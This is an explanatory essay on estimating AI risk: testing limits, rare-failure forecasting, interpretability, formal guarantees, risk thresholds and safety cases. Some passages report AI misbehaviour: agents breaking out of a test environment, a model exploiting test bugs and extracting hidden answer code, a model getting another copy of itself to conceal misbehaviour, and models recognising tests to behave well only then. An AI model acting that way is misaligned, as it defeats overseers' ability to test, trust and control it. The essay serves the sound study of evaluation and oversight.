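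His main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If criminals get around the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change the safeguards or close accounts, but it can do neither with a downloaded model. In the three-stage model, the developer has given up its last move, so it has to anticipate how attackers will adapt before it releases the weights.

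Profiles of this kind would make the error with the averages easier to avoid, because analysts could estimate each step separately for each type of attacker. But they would not predict attackers' choices, since all six attributes describe what an attacker can do rather than what he wants, including the time horizon, which is only how long he can wait. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker will strike only when success is very likely, so two groups with identical resources can have very different success rates. Analysts would also need to estimate how many attackers fit each profile.

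### When past frequencies are enough

An insurer can price next year's losses from mass phishing largely from past frequencies, without knowing why a particular criminal chose a particular victim. Thousands of criminals send the messages, no single customer's defences change their plans much, and the insurer sees the results soon enough to correct its prices.

Past frequencies are less useful for predicting change. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system meant to forecast international crises with 80% accuracy. Simple models could come close to that using little more than whether a country had been in crisis before, but they were useless in practice because they missed every new conflict and every return to peace. A forecast that next year's cyberattacks will resemble this year's could likewise score well until attackers found an important new use for AI.

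A fixed estimate is also good enough if nothing the attacker could plausibly learn would change his choice. In Brown and Cox's example, suppose research could only move plan B's chance of success from 60% to 40% or 80%, and plan A's from 30% to 25% or 35%. The attacker would choose B whatever he found, so the defender could safely plan for B without knowing what he had learned.

Analysts choosing a safeguard that attackers can see and avoid need a model of the attackers' reasoning, particularly if a few capable groups could do most of the harm. Safeguards on AI models are often of this kind. Suppose criminals use a company's model in 100 successful attacks a year, and new safeguards end this use. If the criminals carry out 80 of those attacks with another model, the company has prevented only 20, although it records a reduction of 100. To estimate the 80, an analyst has to know which other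 models are available, how well they work and how hard it is to switch.

The analyst can sometimes do that without a full game-theoretic model. She can ask experts what attackers would do under each proposed safeguard, and compare their answers with what happened after similar changes. She can also look for safeguards that work however the attackers respond, such as the bank's two-day hold on payments to new accounts. Where attackers can secretly test many options before using one, direct estimates of their choice deserve little trust, and it is better to hedge between targets. Adaptation is harder to predict for AI systems that might behave differently under test than for human attackers, who at least leave records of how they have adapted.

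## Can testing or inspection show that an AI system will not fail?

An AI system can cause harm without a human attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer is in a better position to predict such harm than a company is to predict crime, because the developer can run the system many times before release and examine everything inside it. Testing and inspection both provide useful evidence, but neither can yet support the claim that a serious failure is extremely rare, which a developer needs to establish when millions of people use the same system.

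### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 10,000 test tasks, and it does nothing harmful on any of them. If the chance of a harmful act is p on each task, and the result of one task does not affect another, the chance of a record this clean is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the developer can be 95% confident that p is no higher than that. For n clean trials, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The nursery owner's figure of 600 clean weekends also comes from this rule.

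A bound of 0.0003 sounds low, but at a million tasks a day it allows up to 300 harmful acts a day. The true number may be zero, and 10,000 clean runs can't distinguish the two cases reliably. Stronger claims need far more runs:

| Claim about an agent that does a million tasks a day | Clean test runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 300 harmful acts a day on average | 10,000 |
| At most one a day | 3 million |
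| At most one a year | 1.1 billion |

To show that an agent will fail no more than once in a given period, the developer needs about three clean test runs for every task the agent will do in that period. A single harmful act in the 10,000 runs would raise the upper bound from 300 harmful acts a day to about 470.

All these figures assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the developer notices every failure.

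### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers ran into this limit when they began using software to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

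As programmers find and fix bugs, a program's failure rate often falls along a fairly regular curve. Engineers had hoped to save time by extending this curve to estimate how reliable the program would be after further fixes. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed successive bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this program's curve and found that it would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

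An AI developer who retrains a model after each harmful act faces the same problem, because each remaining failure is harder to find than the last. Retraining can also change how the model behaves on tasks it used to handle well.

Adding a second system doesn't remove the limit either. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and an AI monitor misses one failure in 10,000, multiplying the two rates gives one unnoticed failure in 100 million tasks. That calculation holds only if the two fail independently, unlike the nursery's watering and alarm, and two AI models trained on similar data may well share blind spots. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish such independence by experiment at very low failure rates. The rule of three explains why, since directly confirming a rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million tasks without an unnoticed failure.

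In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that if an analyst starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for some time without failing, she should give it only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. For the agent with 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 10,000 are clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next million are clean is about 1%. She can be more confident only if she has other strong evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

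Testing is still adequate for many purposes. If a shop can tolerate one wrong refund in 1,000 requests, 3,000 clean runs on realistic requests are enough. Butler and Finelli also note that developers can test a system that handles few inputs much faster than customers use it. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. Developers can save much less time this way with AI models that handle millions of requests a day.

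### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures discards information about how close a system came to failing. If a model answers a dangerous request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, a test that makes the request once will probably record a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure what they call the request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which is 1% in this example.

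Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a pattern. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple rule. Beyond some point, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ falls along a straight line:

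log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release. In an invented case, the worst request among 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the worst among 1,000 has 0.01. The base-10 logarithm has halved, from −4 to −2. If it halves again with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

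| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 |

A developer who made each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. But the near misses suggest that somebody will eventually find a request that makes the system fail about half the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but omits other wordings of it. Across four models, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates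 are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

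The method assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the tail, so that worse requests are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. If one request in 50,000 instead contains a phrase that triggers completely different behaviour, a test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including no such request, and the line fitted to its scores would then underestimate the risk. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when attackers adapt.

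The largest deployments in the experiments had at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, because this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. But each further tenfold increase relies on the same assumption about the tail, with no data to check it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar approach to forecast the chance that at least one future request will exceed a chosen danger level. If one request in 100,000 exceeds it, the chance is about 10% over 10,000 requests and 63% over 100,000.

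### When a system's conduct changes the score

An AI model may try to score well without doing the task, and the result then depends on how the testers treat that behavior.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

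| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no results for several of the long tasks it most needed.

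Suppose a risk model assumes that AI can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack once its time horizon exceeds 40 hours. The risk model would then predict that the AI can carry out the attack under the second and third figures but not under the first. Even if experts estimated every other parameter perfectly, the answer would still depend on a scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the AI model was not far beyond others of its time, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

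Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, also weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Then only 1,000 of its 10,000 clean runs are evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises from 300 harmful acts a day to 3,000. If the agent recognises every test, more tests of the same kind provide no evidence. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they can't easily find out what share of them a model still recognises.

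METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI had also reported internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected this behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been detected too. METR would worry more about a future model with much less visible misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

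This can make a clean record very weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to hide misbehaviour, and that such a model would pass a set of tests 90% of the time. If a well-behaved model always passes, a pass lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 9%. METR thinks that ruling out concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before release.

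### Calculating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to calculate the chance of a rare failure from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such an estimate would not depend on how many tests are run or how the model behaves in them. ARC explains that a highly intelligent system might not fall for a staged opportunity to misbehave, so running it on many inputs may not reveal what it would do in unusual situations.

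*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why testing by sampling can miss rare failures. If a failure is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n runs will almost always contain none, so probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ look identical. At a billion runs a day, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means a failure every ten days on average, while 10⁻²⁰ means one every 270 million years.

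For a very simple network, we can calculate such a probability directly. Suppose the network adds four independent random inputs, each from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fails if the total exceeds 10. The total also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the network fails only when the total is more than five standard deviations above average, which has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. Someone who ran the network a million times would probably see no failures and could not tell this risk from zero.

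*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. The method starts from a description of the inputs and calculates how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any particular input. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first is the average, the second describes how the values spread and vary together, and higher ones describe departures from a bell curve.

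On networks with four hidden layers (those between input and output) of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. They did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

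The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. It was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four, but with eight layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the current software is often slower than sampling.

A bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues used networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific, complicated departures from the bell curve important, and the method does not track these. ARC hopes to update the calculation at every step of training, starting from the random network, but has not yet shown how. When it announced a prize contest, ARC acknowledged that even its work on random networks is incomplete.

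If the programme succeeds, its likelihood estimates will come from a mechanism inside the AI model. Wu and colleagues conjecture that this method can always match or beat sampling if the analyst has the network's training history, but this is unproven. A researcher at ARC, writing for himself, says that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using a trained network's structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. The group would also need to describe mathematically the inputs that real users supply and what counts as a catastrophe.

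### What interpretability can supply

Interpretability researchers have almost completely understood some trained networks, but only extremely small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers ask whether they can calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they can estimate it by testing the network.

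For a network with 10 parameters, researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they still can't fully explain one with 432 parameters and 16 internal neurons, which is right 95.3% of the time. They know what five of the neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, which the researchers have not worked out.

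They also used what they had learned to hand-design a larger network that is right 99% of the time. So they know how a network could do the task, but not exactly how the trained one does it. They think matching the efficiency of sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough. Large language models have billions of parameters or more.

Partial understanding of a model can be useful even if it doesn't meet ARC's standard, which is deliberately strict. If researchers find a part of a model that detects tests and switches off harmful behaviour, the developer has a strong reason not to release the model. If they find no such part, the model may still do this through a part they don't understand. Interpretability can therefore reveal some dangers, but it can't yet show that a large model has none.

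In the worst case, inspecting only the finished model may never be enough. The ARC researcher points out that most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method of reading its code reveals more than running it would. If a model's weights were equally hard to read, inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the model. This is one reason ARC wants to follow a network through training and record each structure as it forms.

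### Proving safety within a model of the world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious alternative in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
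- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

The nursery illustrates all three. In the world model, watering brings the soil to 60% moisture, and the soil then loses at most 1.5 percentage points an hour. The specification is that moisture must never fall below 20%. The owner adds a simple timer that runs the pump if 24 hours have passed since the last watering. In that time the soil can lose at most 36 points, which leaves at least 24%, so the proof is complete. The proof holds whatever the AI system decides, and nobody has to understand how the system works.

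The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability, in which case the proof uses both probabilities and mechanisms. If the world model includes a pump that jams on one weekend in 20, the owner can prove at best that the soil stays moist enough with a probability of at least 95%. Even if the deduction is flawless, the 5% chance of a jam is an ordinary likelihood estimate and could be wrong.

Critics object that a proof about a world model may not hold in the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has models of the physical world detailed and accurate enough for strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. In a heatwave, the soil might lose 2 points an hour and end at 12%, and the seedlings would die even though the proof contained no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent their own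 uncertainty. This helps when the drying rate is uncertain, but not when the modeller has left out a process, such as the gardener watering one pot by hand.

The specification can also omit something important. The owner's rule allows the AI system to flood the bench, because it sets no upper limit on moisture. She can easily add one, but nobody knows how to define harm to people in general as precisely. ARC's approach has the same gap. The ARC researcher notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and calls the question of what to align an AI system to the most neglected part of the group's work.

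Current AI models are also opaque, which makes it hard to prove anything about them directly. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI designs that developers can verify, and want hard guarantees for the most severe risks. The British government's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, but no one appears to have published such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI model in ordinary use.

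Guarantees about a narrow barrier are more realistic, because the developer can prove how the barrier behaves without understanding the AI system behind it. The barrier might be a gate that lets an agent send data outside the company only after a fixed check. But the world model has to include every other way out. A proof that OpenAI's agents could not leave their test environment might have been valid at every step and still have wrongly assumed that the shared installation service was harmless. To find the mistake, OpenAI would have had to examine the service or try to break out through it.

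## What should release decisions rest on?

Neither testing nor inspection can yet rule out a serious failure, but developers have to decide whether to release each new model. They could require the estimated risk to stay below a limit, the model to withstand certain severe scenarios, or both.

Suppose a company is about to release a voice-cloning model. Its risk limit is a 1% chance that criminals use the model to steal more than $10 million in the first year. For its scenario test, it assumes that skilled criminals try to copy a real finance director's voice and that the stronger of the model's two safeguards has already failed. The other safeguard must still stop them. The rules can disagree:

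| Version of the model | Chance of losses above $10 million | Withstands the scenario? | Risk limit | Scenario test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | Yes | Release | Release | Release |
| B | 0.2% | No | Release | Hold | Hold |
| C | 4% | Yes | Hold | Release | Hold |

Version B's estimated risk is low because its stronger safeguard almost never fails, but the weaker one can't stop skilled criminals by itself. Version C protects real people's voices well, but criminals can use it to invent a convincing bank official, which the scenario doesn't cover.

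Requiring a model to pass both a likelihood-based test and a mechanistic one is the most cautious rule, but how much safety it adds depends on whether the two tests have the same errors. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the errors are unrelated, it has only a 4% chance of passing both. If both tests miss the same route to harm, the chance is still 20%. Requiring both also holds back more safe models. If a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each test, and the errors are unrelated, the company will hold back 19% of its safe models.

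### The case for a limit on risk

A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator is willing to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. AI companies instead mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they must add safeguards.

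Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they concern harm directly, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also measure different dangers in the same units, so a company can spend consistently on preventing them. A company that sets its limit in advance can't wait to see an estimate before deciding what risk is acceptable, but it can still use any safeguard that brings the risk below the limit.

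Risk is hard to estimate, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about malicious groups and society's weak points. A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate.

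"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate above the risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but it would not automatically decide whether the model is released.

The fraud example shows how to turn a limit on expected loss into a capability threshold. With the original values for the other inputs, the expected loss is $2.5 million multiplied by the chance that the employee believes the voice. If the limit is $1 million, that chance must stay below 0.40. The company would then look for the listening-test score that corresponds to 0.40 and use it as the capability threshold. If criminals later double their attempts, the threshold should fall to the score that corresponds to 0.20, even though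 the model has not changed.

Koessler and colleagues' caution still seems right, even though Righetti, SaferAI and others have published the kind of estimates that were missing before 2024. SaferAI's researchers advise against using their estimates for decisions without further validation, and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting at Oxford about sorting AI systems by expected harm. It recommends using numerical estimates wherever possible, and a set of representative scenarios where the margins of error are unacceptably large. It would rely on capabilities alone only if scenarios were also impossible. This nearly reverses the 2024 advice, although Schuett contributed to both papers.

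Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks suit numerical limits, because organizations already report incidents and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. They find the severity of a loss of control over AI much harder to estimate. For a danger like that, the full scenario could define the top tier, and parts of it could define the lower tiers. For example, if the scenario were an AI agent copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal, an agent that copied itself but was easy to remove would belong in a lower tier.

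### What the limit applies to

Older industries disagree on the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people, with limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. They found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. An AI regulator could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

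The number also means little unless it's clear which risks it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. An AI company with a limit of 1% per scenario could pass by defining its scenarios more narrowly. Ten separate scenarios with a 0.5% chance each would all pass, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 5%.

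The choice of event matters just as much. As with the 1,000 fraud attempts, a harm that is very unlikely in any one conversation with an AI model can be almost certain over a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* compares this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. If the forecaster means that some rain fell on 40% of similar days, the day may well stay dry. If she means that it will rain for about 40% of the day, it will almost certainly rain at some point.

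The paper warns of "risk hacking", where companies choose whichever interpretation makes their systems look safest. A company that counts only the harms it has observed could even reach an estimate of zero by collecting less data. The paper recommends asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would make it harder for a company to hide an unfavorable estimate.

For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, a limit usually applies to the increase in risk caused by AI, so someone also has to choose a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. If each release may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the company's previous model, ten releases in a row could pass while the chance rose by ten points. Comparing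 every release with the same starting point would reveal the rise.

### Rules from nuclear power, aviation and finance

The table shows how three older industries combine fixed tests with probabilities, using examples from Touzet and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues.

| Industry | Fixed test | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must prevent core damage after a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst single safety failure happens at the same time | In the UK, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
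| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off | In the US, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Finance | Regulators test whether a bank could withstand a severe recession or a sharp fall in the markets | Banks estimate the loss that they would exceed on only a small share of days, and compare it with a limit they have set |

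Nuclear analysts estimate the frequency of core damage, then the chance that radioactive material escapes, and then the harm to people and the environment. Suppose core damage happens once in 20,000 years, material escapes in one case out of ten, and a particular neighbour dies in one release out of 50. Her yearly risk of dying this way is then one in 10 million, which counts as broadly acceptable in the UK. If a risk is above the broadly acceptable level but still tolerable, operators usually have to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

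Under the American aviation limit, a fleet flying 100 million hours a year could expect at most one such failure every ten years. Butler and Finelli's work implies that engineers can't confirm such a low rate for software by testing, so they need other evidence about its design to show that it meets the limit.

The financial rules show most clearly why a probability alone is not enough. Two banks might both expect to lose more than $1 million on 5% of days. On those days, one might lose $1.5 million on average and the other $50 million. Banks can also calculate this average, but it still depends on their estimates for rare events. A regulator who asks whether a bank would survive a particular recession doesn't need to know how likely the recession is.

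### Should AI companies do the same?

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers should also combine the two methods, because all five industries they surveyed do. But they did not compare these industries with any that rely on one method, so the survey can't show that combining the methods made the industries safer. Cybersecurity, the closest of the five to AI misuse, supports their argument least. Its fixed methods include scoring the severity of software flaws and searching for unsafe interactions, and neither shows that a system can withstand an attack.

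A better argument is that the two methods tend to fail in different ways. A fixed test still works if the analyst has misjudged how likely the scenario is, and a broad risk estimate can include dangers that the test leaves out. This also applies to AI if developers can run fixed tests that are worth passing. Even without a workable list of accidents, they can test individual safeguards, such as by checking whether a model gives dangerous answers when one of its filters is switched off.

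Passing such a test shows only that the system is safe under the test's assumptions. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner shortly after it left New York, and the pilot had to land on the Hudson River. The rule about climbing after an engine failure did not cover the loss of both engines. In the voice-cloning example, the company assumes that one safeguard still works, but thieves who steal the model and run it on their own computers may be able to remove both at once.

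Touzet and colleagues also claim that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. None of the rules in the table achieves this. The aviation limit explicitly allows a small chance of disaster, and the nuclear test assumes only one additional failure. If this demand were taken literally, a safeguard that leaves a risk of 1 in a billion would fail just as one that leaves a risk of 1 in 100 would.

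For the worst harms, a more workable rule would require a barrier that holds however often people or AI systems try to get past it. Guaranteed safe AI aims to prove that a barrier will hold in this way, but developers can't yet do this for current systems. Touzet and colleagues suspect that such barriers will become necessary around the time risk models become less useful, because AI systems will have outgrown the benchmarks or will routinely hide their abilities. A developer might then have neither a reliable estimate nor a proof, and could not release the system under a rule that requires both.

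European law already bans some uses of AI without requiring a probability estimate first. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of police using live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, which the Act prohibits with some exceptions. Under the paper's interpretation, the Act puts severity first, and probability matters only for systems that could do serious harm. This prevents a severe but unlikely harm from looking small in an average. But guaranteeing an outcome is harder than prohibiting a use. If a regulator banned the release of models that help people build biological weapons, companies would still have to judge whether a particular model does.

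### What the EU asks of developers

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to testing their models, modelling the large-scale risks, estimating those risks and monitoring the models after release. They must also specify an acceptable level of risk, determine whether their model meets it, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead.

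Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can rely on this chapter to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may also indicate what other countries will expect.

The code sets much looser requirements for the form of the estimate. A developer can give a single word, such as "moderate", or pair a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Only the ranges can be checked against a numerical limit. Two companies could both rate a risk "low" when one means a 1 in 1,000 chance and the other means 1 in 20, a fiftyfold difference.

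Developers also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, since the public bears much of the harm. As long as developers set them, a developer can follow the code's procedure carefully and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

### What developers do now

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks from their AI systems would be intolerable. They could use capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. Most have chosen capabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that this was still the usual practice. They object that a capability threshold mainly shows that harm is possible, not how likely it is.

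SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of twelve developers, with overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could have a reason to lower theirs.

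These scores reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, under which companies should state the probability and severity of harm they accept. The researchers also scored companies' written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. But vague policies are a problem under any decision rule, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken them. The researchers calculate that a company could score 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

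The law may discourage companies from being more precise. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. A company takes less legal risk by promising to keep a risk "acceptable" than by promising to keep it below 1%, because a definite limit is easier for regulators to enforce. Regulators could remove this advantage by specifying what every policy must contain.

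### Arguing that a system is safe

Some developers have also begun to use safety cases. A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough and sets out the claims and evidence that support it, whereas a risk model describes how a source of danger could lead to harm.

For the voice-cloning model, the main claim might be that criminals cannot use it to impersonate a finance director. One supporting claim is that the model copies a voice only after the speaker reads a consent statement aloud. The evidence could be a test in which the model rejected every recording that lacked the statement. The company would then look for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument fails. For example, a criminal might splice the statement together from recordings of the director's speeches.

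In a safety case for frontier AI, a company usually argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain the model, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The company can use a risk estimate or a passed scenario test as evidence for any of these claims. It can therefore use a safety case to justify a release under any of the three decision rules, but the case still needs a standard for what counts as safe enough.

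Touzet and colleagues warn against using a safety case instead of a risk model. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support its claims, which they can find without exploring every way harm could happen. They also often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. For example, they might replace "Criminals cannot impersonate the director" with "20 paid testers failed to impersonate the director in a week", which is easier to establish but doesn't cover criminals who keep trying for longer.

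If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. A risk model with many uncertain steps has a similar problem, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. But an uncertain risk model can still be useful, for example to compare safeguards, while a safety case with 60% confidence has failed to show that the system is safe.

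Leveson objects that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice the evidence that it is safe. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. The voice-cloning company could pay a second team to get a director's voice past the consent check by any means, and add each successful method to the risk model before deciding on the release.
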